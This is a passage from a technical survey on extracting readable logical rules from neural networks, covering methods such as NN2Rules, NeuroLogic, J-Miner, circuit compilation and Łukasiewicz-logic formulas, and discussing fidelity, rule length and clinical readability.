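| Task | Surrogate only: fidelity (%) | With hidden layers: fidelity (%) | Gain (points) | Rules, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 92.4 ± 1.1 | 92.4 ± 1.1 | 0 | 3.6, 3.6 |
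| Breast cancer, type | 89.1 ± 3.6 | 89.6 ± 3.6 | 0.5 | 5.2, 6.8 |
| Breast cancer, receptors | 93.7 ± 1.1 | 94.7 ± 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.2, 5.9 |
| MAGIC | 90.4 ± 1.7 | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 1.1 | 5.0, 7.4 |
| Credit repayment | 91.1 ± 0.1 | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 1.3 | 3.6, 5.1 |

ECLAIRE beat its plain surrogate by 38 points on XOR. The surrogate failed because C5.0 searches one cut at a time. A better search finds the pattern from the network's inputs and outputs alone, with fewer than four rules, so the hidden layers add nothing on this task.

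Those rules are 96.7% accurate but disagree with the network on 7.6% of cases. Since the rules are wrong on only 3.3% of cases, they must be right and the network wrong on at least 4.3%. The rules therefore match the true labels more closely than they match the network. Although the method searched the hidden layers, its rules do not reproduce those network mistakes.

On the other tasks, the hidden layers remove between a twentieth and a sixth of the surrogate's disagreement with the network. Only the gain on credit repayment is clearly larger than the spread between runs. The extra rules could account for part of the gains, and a fairer control would let the surrogate add as many rules of its own. However, adding an AND to an OR can only turn a no into a yes, so the hidden layers can't correct a case where the surrogate wrongly gives yes.

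Hemker and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers matter more on harder tasks. The results on XOR and credit repayment fit this, since the gain is zero on XOR and largest on credit repayment, where the network is right only slightly more than 70% of the time. The tumour results fit less well, because the gain is twice as large for receptors as for tumour type, though the 2021 networks were much more accurate on receptors. With only five tasks and gains this small, the trend is a reasonable guess.

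Compared with ECLAIRE's rules, CGXplain's may also rely on more of the same features as the network, a benefit that fidelity can't measure. Hemker and colleagues ranked the features by how much the rules use them and compared the ranking with the ones that SHAP and LIME give for the network. CGXplain's ranking agreed with these better than ECLAIRE's did on every task, but SHAP and LIME are themselves approximations.

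Newer work still tends to report measures other than fidelity. For example, *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts rules that are up to 94% accurate from a network with one hidden layer that is 96.3% accurate, and compares them with ECLAIRE's rules, which were 91.8% accurate on XOR. Given the accuracies of the *xDNN(ASP)* rules and the network, the fidelity could be anything from 90.3% to 97.7%.

### NeuroLogic: rules over hidden units

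*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced NeuroLogic, which first writes the rule in terms of hidden units and translates it into input features later. For each class, it looks for units that are on for at least 95% of the class's cases and that don't have this role for other classes. It then goes back one layer and picks the units that contribute most to those units, measured by weight times output.

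NeuroLogic gives each of these contributing units a threshold, chosen to put as many cases of the class as possible above it and as many other cases as possible below. Each unit then provides a true/false condition, such as "unit 5 is at or above its threshold". NeuroLogic records which combinations of these conditions occur among the class's training cases and joins them with OR. This is again an empirical truth table, but over hidden units instead of concepts.

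The method avoids layer-by-layer rewriting, so it can handle much larger networks. Geng and colleagues applied it to a digit classifier with four layers of 256 units and to ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. On test digits, the network is 97.64% accurate and the rules are 89.38% accurate, so the fidelity is between 87.0% and 91.7%. For ResNet50, the network is 76.13% accurate and the rules are 71.27% accurate, so the fidelity could be anywhere from 47% to 95%.

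The rules are far too long to read as they stand. The digit rules average 1,636 ANDs per class, over about 18 hidden units, and the ResNet50 rules have 236 ANDs per class.

### Translating the hidden units

A rule over hidden units also needs an explanation of what each unit responds to. In a ReLU network, a condition on a unit in the first hidden layer translates exactly into a linear inequality over the inputs. In the |x₁ − x₂| network, the rule "either unit is at least 0.5" has perfect fidelity, and its first condition means "x₁ exceeds x₂ by at least 0.5". An inequality over two inputs is readable, but a unit in the digit network has 784 pixels as inputs.

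Geng and colleagues translate rules over hidden units into rules over inputs differently for different networks. On a data set of 150 iris flowers, their rules over hidden units gave the same confusion matrix as the network. They then used an optimisation program to approximate the linear inequalities with thresholds on single measurements, such as "petal length at most −0.743" on a rescaled axis. The translated rules were 95.83% accurate, about the same as the 96.67% of an ordinary decision tree fitted directly to the data.

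For digits, they compared the brightest pixels of each image with the largest weights of each unit. The translation lowered accuracy by about six points to 83.44%, after forming the rules had already lowered it by eight.

For ResNet50, they masked parts of a photograph to find the region that switches a unit's condition from true to false, and a person then named what these regions had in common. One resulting rule is that a picture with a nose, ears and legs shows an English springer spaniel. It covers all 892 pictures of that class, but this figure does not count pictures of other classes that also satisfy the rule. The worded rule fits any dog, so it omits whatever lets the units tell a springer from other dogs.

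The units' names are also uncertain. Geng and colleagues describe unit 1196 as responding to the surroundings of a garbage truck, such as the road and nearby buildings, and later as responding to the truck's body. If the name is wrong, a reader would learn little from checking the logic of a rule that contains this unit.

The later abstract *NEUROLOGIC*, listed on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), describes a version that takes hidden units from any chosen layer. It reports a test on a Transformer, the architecture behind language models, that classifies the sentiment of text. The same translation problem affects networks that take graphs such as molecules as input. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that rule-based methods for these networks often measure fidelity on intermediate concepts that people can't interpret,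 so the final explanations shown to users may be unreliable even when the score is high.

### Hidden units with words for names

The strongest evidence that using the hidden layers helps comes from text, where single words are poor features. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from language models fine-tuned to classify messages, for instance as spam or toxic. It converts a hidden state into scores over the model's vocabulary, so that each internal signal has a word as its name. A rule for negative sentiment might use the signals "worse" and "amazing", which can both be active when neither word is in the text.

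The baseline was a set of rules fitted to the words in the text, using the same learner and the same number of variables. Across five yes/no tasks, the rules over internal signals averaged 19 points higher in fidelity than this baseline. Rules using 16 signals matched the model on 91.6% of cases. Always giving the model's more common answer would match it on 50% to 57% of cases.

Signals from later layers are closer to the answer, so high fidelity is partly to be expected, as it was when the network's answer leaked into the rewritten inputs of Sushil and colleagues. Gao and colleagues reduce the problem by excluding the words that name the classes and the text position where the model gives its answer. On the 281 test cases across six tasks where the model's answer was wrong, the rules over signals matched that answer 66.2% of the time and the rules over words 50.9%, about what a coin toss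 would give. The internal signals therefore carry some information about the model's mistakes, though the rules miss a third of them.

To use these rules without running the original model, Gao and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from the text which signals would be active, then applied the unchanged rules to its predictions. Across the six tasks, fidelity to the original model rose from 88.8% with the real signals to 91.1% with the predicted ones. It reached 93.3% when they also trained the small network to match the original model's answers. Gao and colleagues found that this second gain came from errors in the predicted signals that more often pushed the rules towards the model's answer, not from more accurate predictions of the signals. As a result, "amazing" became a less accurate name for what the original model had computed.

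## Exact translation into Boolean rules, and why the rules get long: NN2Rules

All the methods so far lose some agreement with the network, but when the inputs are discrete, rules can match it exactly. With ten yes/no concepts, a program can run the network on all 1,024 inputs and write a minterm for each input that gets a yes. Running every input is infeasible with the 90 intensive-care features. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) presents an algorithm that derives an exact list of rules from the weights instead.

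NN2Rules requires each feature to take one of a few values, so a number such as age has to be divided into bands. The network trains on the same bands, so the banding may lower accuracy but can't make the rules disagree with the network.

### Carrying the weights along

NN2Rules describes each hidden unit by a list of entries. Each entry has a condition on the features, along with the weights and constant that give the unit's output when the condition holds. For a first-layer unit, these are the unit's own weights and constant in entries where it is on, and zeros where it is off.

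To find the conditions, the algorithm first shifts the weights so that none is negative and corrects the constant to match. It then picks feature values one at a time until their weights add up to more than the threshold. The remaining features can't lower the sum, so the unit is on regardless of their values. The same idea gave the exact rule for the four-concept example, where LEN pruning failed.

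For a unit in a later layer, the algorithm takes one entry from each unit that feeds it, joins their conditions with AND and drops any combination that contradicts itself. For each remaining combination, it sums the linear formulas using the later unit's weights to get a new linear formula in the original features. It then repeats the search on this formula to split the combination into cases where the unit is on and cases where it is off. At the output, the "on" conditions are the rules for predicting yes.

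For example, a network might have three yes/no inputs and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₃ − x₁), and output yes if h₁ + h₂ is at least 0.5. The first unit is on only when x₁ and x₂ are both true, and the second only when x₃ is true and x₁ is false.

| h₁ | h₂ | Condition | h₁ + h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₁ ∧ x₃ | – | impossible |
| on | off | x₁ ∧ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 1 | yes |
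| off | on | ¬x₁ ∧ x₃ | x₃ − x₁ = 1 | yes |
| off | off | all other inputs | 0 | no |

The rule is (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃), so the output equals x₂ when x₁ is true and x₃ when x₁ is false. It matches the network on all eight inputs.

The guarantee doesn't extend to graded scores. With scores of 0.45, 0.7 and 0.6, both units output 0.15, so the "impossible" pattern occurs and the network's answer is no. Rounding the scores gives (0, 1, 1), and the rule's answer is then yes. An exact formula for such scores needs a logic with degrees of truth.

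If six units each have a list of 100 entries, joining the lists could mean checking 10¹² combinations. NN2Rules avoids this by making every condition cover the features in a fixed order, starting with the first and skipping none. Two conditions are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and their AND is the longer one. Six lists of 100 therefore merge into at most 600 conditions.

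However, the fixed feature order can split one rule into several. The condition ¬x₁ ∧ x₃ skips x₂, so NN2Rules has to write it as two rules, one with x₂ true and one with x₂ false. The three-input network gets three rules instead of two, and reordering the features would not reduce that number. Lal and Mithal leave this problem to future research. Running Quine–McCluskey on the finished list would merge some of the split rules.

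### Four benchmark data sets

Lal and Mithal trained networks with hidden layers of six and three units on four public data sets. The tasks were to predict an income above $50,000 from census data, the use of contraception from a 1987 Indonesian survey, admission to a nursery school, and whether a car is acceptable to buyers. They list only the rules that predict yes, and a case that satisfies none of them counts as no. They also made a shorter list of only the rules that at least one training case satisfies.

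They compared these with two decision trees, one fitted to the true labels and one, which they call TREPAN, fitted to the network's answers. The table gives fidelity on test cases.

| Task | Tree on labels (%) | "TREPAN" (%) | Short list (%) | Rules: short list | Rules: full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 94.1 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 553 | 12,802 |
| Contraception | 82.0 | 93.6 | 95.9 | 134 | 2,064 |
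| Nursery | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 242 | 280 |
| Cars | 93.1 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 163 | 182 |

The full list has 100% fidelity on every task by design. These tasks are small enough that the algorithm wasn't strictly needed. The car data has 1,728 possible inputs and the census data has 108,864, so a computer could run the network on every one in seconds. NN2Rules would be more useful on problems with many more features, which Lal and Mithal didn't try.

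The comparison is a little unfair to TREPAN. Craven and Shavlik's original algorithm makes up new cases and runs the network on them, so that at least 1,000 cases support each split, however deep in the tree. Lal and Mithal's simplified version used only the training cases, yet it still beat the short list on cars and nearly matched it on nursery. Lal and Mithal don't report the trees' sizes, so it's unclear which method gives the more readable result at the same fidelity.

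They also sorted the full list by how many training cases each rule covers and measured fidelity as they added rules, starting from none, which means always answering no. On the census data, the first few rules account for most of the agreement, and the short list reaches 99.2% with 4% of the rules. Fidelity rises much more slowly on the car data, where the short list has 90% of the rules and reaches only 94.5%.

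In the census task, 12,249 of the 12,802 rules match no training case. They describe what the network would do with kinds of people absent from its training data. Deleting them has almost no effect on test cases from the same survey, but they could matter if someone used the network on a different population.

Lal and Mithal also measured fidelity on just the test cases that the network got wrong, since people often want rules to find out why a model fails. On nursery, the short list matched the network on 53.1% of these cases and the simplified TREPAN on 87.5%. On cars, the figures were 53.8% and 38.5%. These percentages are consistent with 32 mistakes on nursery and 13 on cars, so the two methods would differ by eleven cases on nursery and only two on cars.

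Deleting a yes rule can only change answers from yes to no, so the nursery mistakes that the short list failed to reproduce were all cases where the network wrongly answered yes. On contraception, the short list was slightly more accurate than the network (65.4% against 64.7%). These figures are consistent with a test set of 295 women, in which the list corrected seven of the network's mistakes and added five of its own. Anyone using the list to study the network's errors would have missed those seven.

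### How the number of patterns grows

The exact list can get long in two ways, the first of which is that the network can have many activation patterns. A network with h hidden units has up to 2ʰ patterns, which is 512 for the nine units above and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Many can't occur, like the first row of the three-input table, and a network with yes/no inputs can't have more patterns than possible inputs. For graded inputs, *REALM* (2026) gives an upper bound on the order of n to the power pL, for p inputs and L layers of at most n units. With two inputs and two layers of 100 units, the bound is about 10⁸ patterns, compared with 2²⁰⁰ combinations of units being on or off. This is still far too many to read, so *REALM* merges patterns into a few groups within which the network is roughly linear, which makes the result inexact.

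*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) keeps the translation exact. The tree has one level for each hidden unit, and each node tests whether that unit is on. A complete tree would double in width at every level, so the paper's program, RENTT, builds only the branches that training cases follow. If a new input needs a missing branch, that branch can still be added from the network's weights.

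RENTT and an older exact method were compared on networks small enough for both, and the trend was extrapolated to 10,000 hidden units. At that size, RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while the older method would need more than 10⁵⁷ seconds.

Each node in this tree tests a weighted sum of many features. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that such trees may be too complex to understand, and they condense them into scores for how much each feature matters. The tree is also exact for graded inputs, because it keeps the weighted sums instead of converting them into AND and OR.

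### At least five of ten

The other reason the rules get long is that weighted sums have to be turned into AND and OR, and this seems to be the larger cause in Lal and Mithal's experiments. Nine hidden units allow at most 512 patterns, but the census list has 12,802 rules for yes, at least 25 per pattern on average. Fragmentation accounts for some of these, and much of the rest probably comes from writing thresholds as ANDs.

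Suppose a patient is at high risk if at least five of ten risk factors are present. A network can compute this with a single hidden unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ − 4), and classify the patient as high risk if the output is at least 0.5. In DNF, the same function needs one term for each set of five factors. That makes 252 terms of five literals each, or 1,260 literals in total.

No DNF for this rule can have fewer than 252 terms. A patient with only the first five factors should get a yes, so some term must be true for this patient. That term can't require any of the other factors. If it also left out one of the first five, it would be true for a patient with only the remaining four, who should get a no. The term must therefore require all five. The same argument applies to every set of five factors, so each of the 252 sets needs its own term.

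*Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a student passes by succeeding in at least three of four subjects. That rule takes four terms. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) uses the general rule "at least k of 2k − 1" and points out that any single decision still has a short explanation. With the ten risk factors, five present factors are enough to explain a yes, and six absent ones are enough to explain a no. A patient can therefore get a short, correct reason even though the complete rule is too long to read. Writing out the rule for no instead hardly helps, since it takes 210 terms of six literals each.

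LENs would do badly here, for the opposite reason from the four-concept example. All ten weights are equal, so pruning removes nothing and every local explanation is a full minterm. The network outputs yes for 638 of the 1,024 possible inputs. A rule made of ten of those minterms would match the network on all 386 no inputs but only 10 of the yes inputs. If all inputs are equally common, its fidelity would be 39%, compared with 62% for a rule that always outputs yes.

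Short formulas can do better than that if some error is acceptable. One is to pair up the factors:

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₅ ∧ x₆) ∨ (x₇ ∧ x₈) ∨ (x₉ ∧ x₁₀).

This version has 10 literals instead of 1,260 and matches the network on 817 of the 1,024 inputs (80%). It gets 95% of the yes inputs right and 55% of the no inputs. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) shows that, for a fixed error rate, a number of terms exponential in the square root of n is enough to approximate "more than half of n". An exact formula needs a number of terms exponential in n.

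But I think the 80% formula is worse than its score suggests. A doctor would read it to mean that factors 1 and 2 are dangerous together and factors 2 and 3 are not. The network treats all ten factors alike, and two of them are never enough.

### What this means for clinical scores

Many clinical scores work like the ten-factor example. They add up points for each finding, and a doctor compares the total with a cut-off. Such a score is already short, exact and easy to use. Translating it into DNF makes it either very long or inexact. A complexity measure that counts DNF terms would give the ten-factor rule a complexity of 252, even though a nurse can apply it by counting the factors present.

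The same probably applies to a network that has learned something close to a score. The rules from the intensive-care ReLU network were long and still didn't match its predictions for a quarter of patients. Some of that length and mismatch may come from writing the rules in DNF, and a better extraction algorithm that still produced DNF wouldn't remove it.

Towell and Shavlik ran into this problem in 1991. Rules built from every set of weights that pushes a unit over its threshold reproduce the network exactly, but they found the number of combinations "impossible to implement". The sets they did find often amounted to "at least N of these M conditions", so they wrote an algorithm that looks for that form directly. It groups similar weights, replaces each with its group's average, drops the groups that can't change the answer, and adjusts the thresholds.

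In their example, a unit has three weights near 6.1, four near 1.1 and a threshold of 10.9. One large weight plus all four small ones comes to 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two large ones come to 12.2, which is above it. The small weights therefore never change the output, and the rule is "at least 2 of A, C and F", the inputs with large weights. A relative cut-off would also have dropped the small weights, but without checking that the output stays the same.

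On two DNA-recognition tasks, these rules did at least as well on test cases as the networks they came from, while rules from a restricted search for plain ANDs did significantly worse. Towell and Shavlik applied the method only to networks that started out as translations of expert rules.

If the weights don't fall into one useful group, their algorithm leaves the rule as a weighted count with a threshold, much like a clinical score. NN2Rules could stop at a similar point, because it carries the weights and constants through to the output before turning them into ANDs. For a network with a handful of patterns, the result would be a few scores, each with a condition for when to use it. It would be exact, and a doctor could probably use it.

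### Circuits that nobody reads

An exact description can also be compact without being readable. A decision diagram for "at least five of ten" tests the factors in a fixed order and merges branches that have the same continuation. It only has to track how many factors have been present and absent so far, so 30 tests are enough. Writing down every path that ends in yes gives 252 terms again. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) notes that a DNF made from such a diagram can be exponentially larger than the diagram. The ordered rules of NN2Rules are also paths of this kind, so merging them into a diagram might shrink the census list considerably.

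Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compile whole networks into Boolean circuits. The inputs must be 0 or 1, and the hidden units must be step units, which output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Each step unit is therefore a Boolean function by itself, whereas a ReLU unit outputs a number. For example, a unit that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52 is (¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B). Shi and colleagues turn each unit into a small circuit, connect the circuits as in the network, and convert the result into a form in which the two sides of an AND never share an input and exactly one branch of a true OR is true.

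These properties let a program count the inputs that give a yes in one pass through the circuit, without listing them. The program multiplies the counts at each AND and adds them at each OR, with a correction for input variables that one branch leaves out.

Their test case was a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. They trained it with smooth units and replaced these with step units before translating it, so any change in its answers came from the replacement. The network was 98.74% accurate, and its circuit had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections. The circuit is too large for a person to read, but it matches the network exactly on all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, and a program can use it to answer questions about the network.

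For one image of a zero, three white pixels are enough to guarantee that the network answers "zero", whatever the values of the other 253 pixels. Shi and colleagues filled in those other pixels so that the image looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero.

They also compared two networks that tell ones from twos, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Over every possible image, the minimum number of pixel flips needed to change the answer averages 11.77 for one network and 3.62 for the other. On the test images, the averages are 4.47 and 2.61. Most of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images look like noise, so the test-image averages are a better guide to how the networks would behave in use.

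Compiling a single unit with 256 inputs produced a circuit that grew exponentially with the number of digits kept in the weights. Accuracy stayed at 98.6% with two digits, but with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding the weights can change the unit's outputs, so the circuit is exact only for the rounded unit.

Without a circuit, even checking whether a given set of rules holds for a network is co-NP-complete in most of the cases Wurm (2025) studies in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*. With a circuit, Shi and colleagues could check, for each pixel, whether turning it on ever changes the answer from "zero" to "one", from "one" to "zero", or both. Most pixels changed the answer in only one direction. If someone trained a mortality network with step units and managed to compile it into a circuit, the same query would settle the puzzle about atrial fibrillation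 in the intensive-care rules by showing whether adding the condition to a patient's record can ever turn a predicted death into a predicted survival.

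## Exact formulas in a logic with degrees of truth

Łukasiewicz logic, which dates from the 1920s, allows exact translation of graded scores too. It gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and computes "not", "or" and "and" by arithmetic on these values.

| Operation | Truth value | When x = 0.6 and y = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| NOT: ¬x | 1 − x | 0.4 |
| Strong OR: x ⊕ y | min(1, x + y) | 1 |
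| Strong AND: x ⊙ y | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.3 |

When x and y are 0 or 1, all three operations give the Boolean answers. A single ReLU unit with both weights 1 and constant −1 computes strong AND exactly. *Cellular automata, many-valued logic, and deep neural networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) also uses one unit for the strong AND of n statements, ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)).

*Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (2025) describes a theorem that McNaughton proved in 1951 as the basis of the connection between Łukasiewicz logic and whole networks. The theorem covers functions whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. Some formula of Łukasiewicz logic computes such a function if and only if the function is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. A ReLU network with integer weights and constants meets these conditions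 whenever its output stays between 0 and 1, so an exact formula for it must exist.

For the |x₁ − x₂| network, the formula is

(x₁ ⊙ ¬x₂) ⊕ (¬x₁ ⊙ x₂).

This is the XOR rule that LENs extract, with Łukasiewicz operations in place of Boolean ones. For the input (0.45, 0.55), the first bracket is max(0, 0.45 + 0.45 − 1) = 0 and the second is 0.55 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. The formula gives 0.10, which matches the network's output, whereas the Boolean rule gave a yes. The LEN algorithm had found the right formula for this network, and all the loss of fidelity came from evaluating that formula with only two truth values.

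### The cost of two truth values

The unit ReLU(x + y − 1) isolates this loss because it involves no pruning, sampling or rule search. For inputs of 0.6 and 0.7, it outputs 0.3, which counts as false at a threshold of 0.5. Booleanization turns both inputs into true, so the Boolean AND outputs true.

If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Boolean AND gives yes for a quarter of inputs, and the unit gives yes for an eighth, those where x + y is at least 1.5. Fidelity is 87.5%, the same as for a rule that always gives no. As the number of concepts grows, the unit gives yes for a smaller share of the inputs where the Boolean rule does, because strong AND adds up how far each score falls short of 1. With three concepts, that share is only a sixth. With ten concepts that all score 0.9, the unit outputs zero, while the Boolean AND is true.

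### From weights to a formula

In *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Zhang and Bölcskei give an algorithm that finds the formula for any ReLU network with integer weights whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. It has three steps. Below, σ(t) is 0 when t is negative, 1 when t is above 1, and t otherwise.

The first step replaces ReLU units with clipped units, since a truth value can't exceed 1. If a unit's sum t is at most 3, three clipped units σ replace it, because σ(t) + σ(t − 1) + σ(t − 2) then equals ReLU(t). When t = 2.4, for example, they output 1, 1 and 0.4.

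The second step finds a formula for each clipped unit by removing its weights one unit at a time. Let f be the weighted sum, and let g be the same sum with the weight of x₁ reduced by 1. Then

σ(f) = (σ(g) ⊕ x₁) ⊙ σ(g + 1).

If g is between 0 and 1, the last factor is 1 and the right side is min(1, g + x₁). If g is between −1 and 0, the bracket is just x₁ and the right side is max(0, x₁ + g). Both equal σ(f). For a negative weight, the algorithm first rewrites σ(f) as ¬σ(1 − f), which reverses the signs. Applied to σ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), which on yes/no inputs means "at least two of three", the rule gives

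((x₂ ⊙ x₃) ⊕ x₁) ⊙ (x₂ ⊕ x₃).

The third step substitutes the units' formulas into one another, layer by layer. The resulting formula equals the network's output for every input in the range, including combinations of values that no data set contains. It is therefore true with a "for all" in front of it, unlike a LEN rule.

Training rarely produces integer weights, so Zhang and Bölcskei extend the method to fractions and arbitrary real numbers. For fractions, they add an operation that divides a truth value by a whole number, then split each unit into several with integer weights. For σ(½x + ⅓y), the common denominator is 6, so the algorithm uses the six units σ(3x + 2y − i), with i from 0 to 5, divides each by 6 and joins the results with ⊕. In the full formula, x and y appear a total of 57 times.

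For real weights, they allow multiplication by any constant between 0 and 1, so the second step can remove a fractional weight in one go. The same unit becomes (½x) ⊕ (⅓y), which mentions each variable once. But the formula contains numbers again, so a reader has to do weighted arithmetic.

Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, remove the requirement that a network's values stay between 0 and 1. They scale the values into that range and add a truth constant for every fraction between 0 and 1. They prove that the resulting logic can express exactly what ReLU networks with rational weights can, apart from the scaling. Adding the ordinary product x·y as another kind of AND lets the logic also express formulas in which one input multiplies another. For 0.6 and 0.7, the product is 0.42, while strong AND gives 0.3, so the reader needs to know which operation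 "and" stands for in a formula.

### Many formulas for one function

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, and so have different formulas. In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) prove that two integer-weight networks compute the same function exactly when one formula can be rewritten into the other in finitely many steps using the axioms of the logic. The result excludes certain degenerate networks, and additional axioms extend it to rational and real weights.

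One of their examples is a network with the formula

(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)).

The axioms allow the terms in the second half to be reordered so that x is next to ¬x. The strong AND of a statement and its negation is zero, so the second half disappears, leaving x ⊙ y. In the network, this removes a branch that is never active, because one of its units is active only when y exceeds x and the other only when x exceeds y.

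Such rewriting can shorten a formula without losing fidelity, as Quine–McCluskey does for Boolean rules. The theorem guarantees that equivalent formulas can be rewritten into each other, but it doesn't give a quick way to find the shortest formula. Deciding whether a Łukasiewicz formula is always true is coNP-complete, so a fast general method for checking whether two formulas are equivalent is unlikely.

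### How long the formulas get

Zhang and Bölcskei prove that the formula for a clipped unit with integer weights has at most 2ᵐ − 1 variable occurrences, where m is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The "at least five of ten" rule needs one such unit, σ(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 4), and the algorithm's formula for it has 461 occurrences. This is shorter than the DNF, which has 1,260 literals, but still far too long to read. The saving comes from nested brackets rather than degrees of truth, since on yes/no inputs the formula is also an ordinary Boolean formula.

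Substituting one layer's formulas into the next multiplies their lengths. Zhang and Bölcskei study a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Its formula is (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), in which x appears four times. Composing five copies of the function takes a network of 15 units and gives a formula in which x appears 4⁵ = 1,024 times. A network with one hidden layer can compute the same composition, but the length of its formula grows doubly exponentially with the number of copies.

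They argue from this that deep networks preserve structure that a formula can make explicit. In a test on random formulas with 4 to 14 variable mentions, the algorithm returned formulas almost as short as the originals. But they built those networks directly from the formulas, so the structure was there from the start. There is no reason to expect gradient training on noisy hospital records to arrange the weights so neatly, and they didn't measure formula length for any trained networks.

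Preto and Finger (2026), in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, avoid the growth. They divide a ReLU unit's output by its largest possible value and multiply the next layer's weights by the same number, rather than replacing the unit with several clipped ones, so the network keeps its size. They also name each unit's output and attach conditions that fix its value, instead of substituting one formula into another. To define z as a third of x, for example, they require that z ⊕ z ⊕ z equals x and that z is at most ⅓. Without the second condition, z could be anything from ⅓ to 1 when x is 1.

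The size of the result grows only polynomially with the size of the network's description. For random networks with ten hidden layers of 50 units, Preto and Finger's program took less than five seconds on average. It rounds the weights to fractions of limited size, so the result is exact for a slightly altered network, as with the circuits Shi and colleagues compiled from rounded weights. Preto and Finger acknowledge that people can't necessarily interpret large logical formulas, and propose automatic verification as the more immediate use.

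### Could a clinician read one?

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, makes the strongest case that a clinician could. He trains networks of clipped units so that every weight settles at −1, 0 or 1. If the constant also has the right value, each unit is a single strong AND or strong OR of its inputs, some of them negated, and the formula can be as short as the network is small. (The "at least two of three" unit fails this test, since its constant of −1 lies between the value for AND, −2, and the value for OR, 0.)

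His main example predicts heart disease from five of 22 features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With b for resting blood pressure, s for ST depression (a change in the heart tracing during exercise), v for the number of narrowed vessels, h for maximum heart rate and a for chest pain classed as asymptomatic, the formula is

disease = ¬(¬b ⊙ ¬s ⊙ ¬v) ⊙ ¬(h ⊙ ¬v ⊙ ¬a).

It was 85.0% accurate on the test patients and found 21 of the 24 with disease. Leandro argues that any clinician can check it by hand with only the definition of strong AND, and that it avoids the arbitrary cut-offs of a decision tree. He summarises it as predicting disease when neither of two sets of reassuring signs is present. One set is normal blood pressure, no ST depression and no narrowed vessels. The other is a high heart rate, no narrowed vessels and symptomatic chest pain.

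That summary treats each sign as either present or absent, while the formula uses degrees of truth. Suppose a patient has b = 0.27, which Leandro counts as normal, a mild ST depression of s = 0.3, no narrowed vessels and asymptomatic chest pain. With cut-offs at 0.5, all three signs in the first set are present, so the verbal rule predicts no disease. In the formula, the first bracket is 1 − 0.27 − 0.3 = 0.43 and the second is 0, so the disease score is 0.57 and the formula predicts disease. A doctor who understood the summary perfectly would get the network's prediction wrong for this patient, although the formula has 100% fidelity.

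The formula is easier to follow as arithmetic. The first bracket is 1 − b − s − v and the second is h − v − a, with negative results counted as zero. The disease score is 1 minus their total. A clinician could use this as a point score, although that is hard to see in the logical notation. Because b = 0.27 means 27% of the way from the lowest to the highest blood pressure in the data, one extreme patient can change everyone else's score.

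The formula's 85% accuracy also needs caution. In Leandro's table of ten runs, the training method that produced this formula averages 60.0% on heart disease, with no variation between runs. He explains that these networks had collapsed to giving the same answer for every input, so the 85% formula can't be one of the ten. The other two training methods averaged 57.0% and 60.7%. Across six data sets, only one run gave a formula in which every unit was exactly a strong AND or OR. That formula, ¬(body shape ⊕ jacket colour), was 97.2% accurate on MONK-3, an artificial benchmark. The ten runs of that method on MONK-3 averaged 71.4%.

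## Training a network so that its formula can be read off

Leandro changes the training so that each unit ends up computing a logical operation, which leaves little to translate afterwards. Other researchers have used similar training to produce Boolean rules. Their methods lose less fidelity in translation, but often result in lower accuracy or a longer rule.

### The entropy layer

The ReLU version of LENs picks its concepts after training, separately for each input. Barbiero and colleagues make that choice during training by replacing the first layer of a ReLU network with an entropy layer, which learns how much each concept matters for each class.

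For a given class, the relevance γⱼ of concept j is the sum of the absolute values of all weights leaving that concept. A softmax then makes the concepts compete:

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ).

The αⱼ sum to 1. The user sets the temperature τ, which gives nearly all the relevance to one concept when low and spreads it evenly when high. The layer divides each αⱼ by the largest to get a score between 0 and 1, then multiplies each concept by its score before applying the weights.

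Training minimises the usual classification loss plus λ·H(α) for each class, where H(α) = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ is the entropy of the concept relevances α. The entropy is zero when one concept has all the relevance and largest when all concepts are equally relevant, so the penalty pushes the network to use few concepts.

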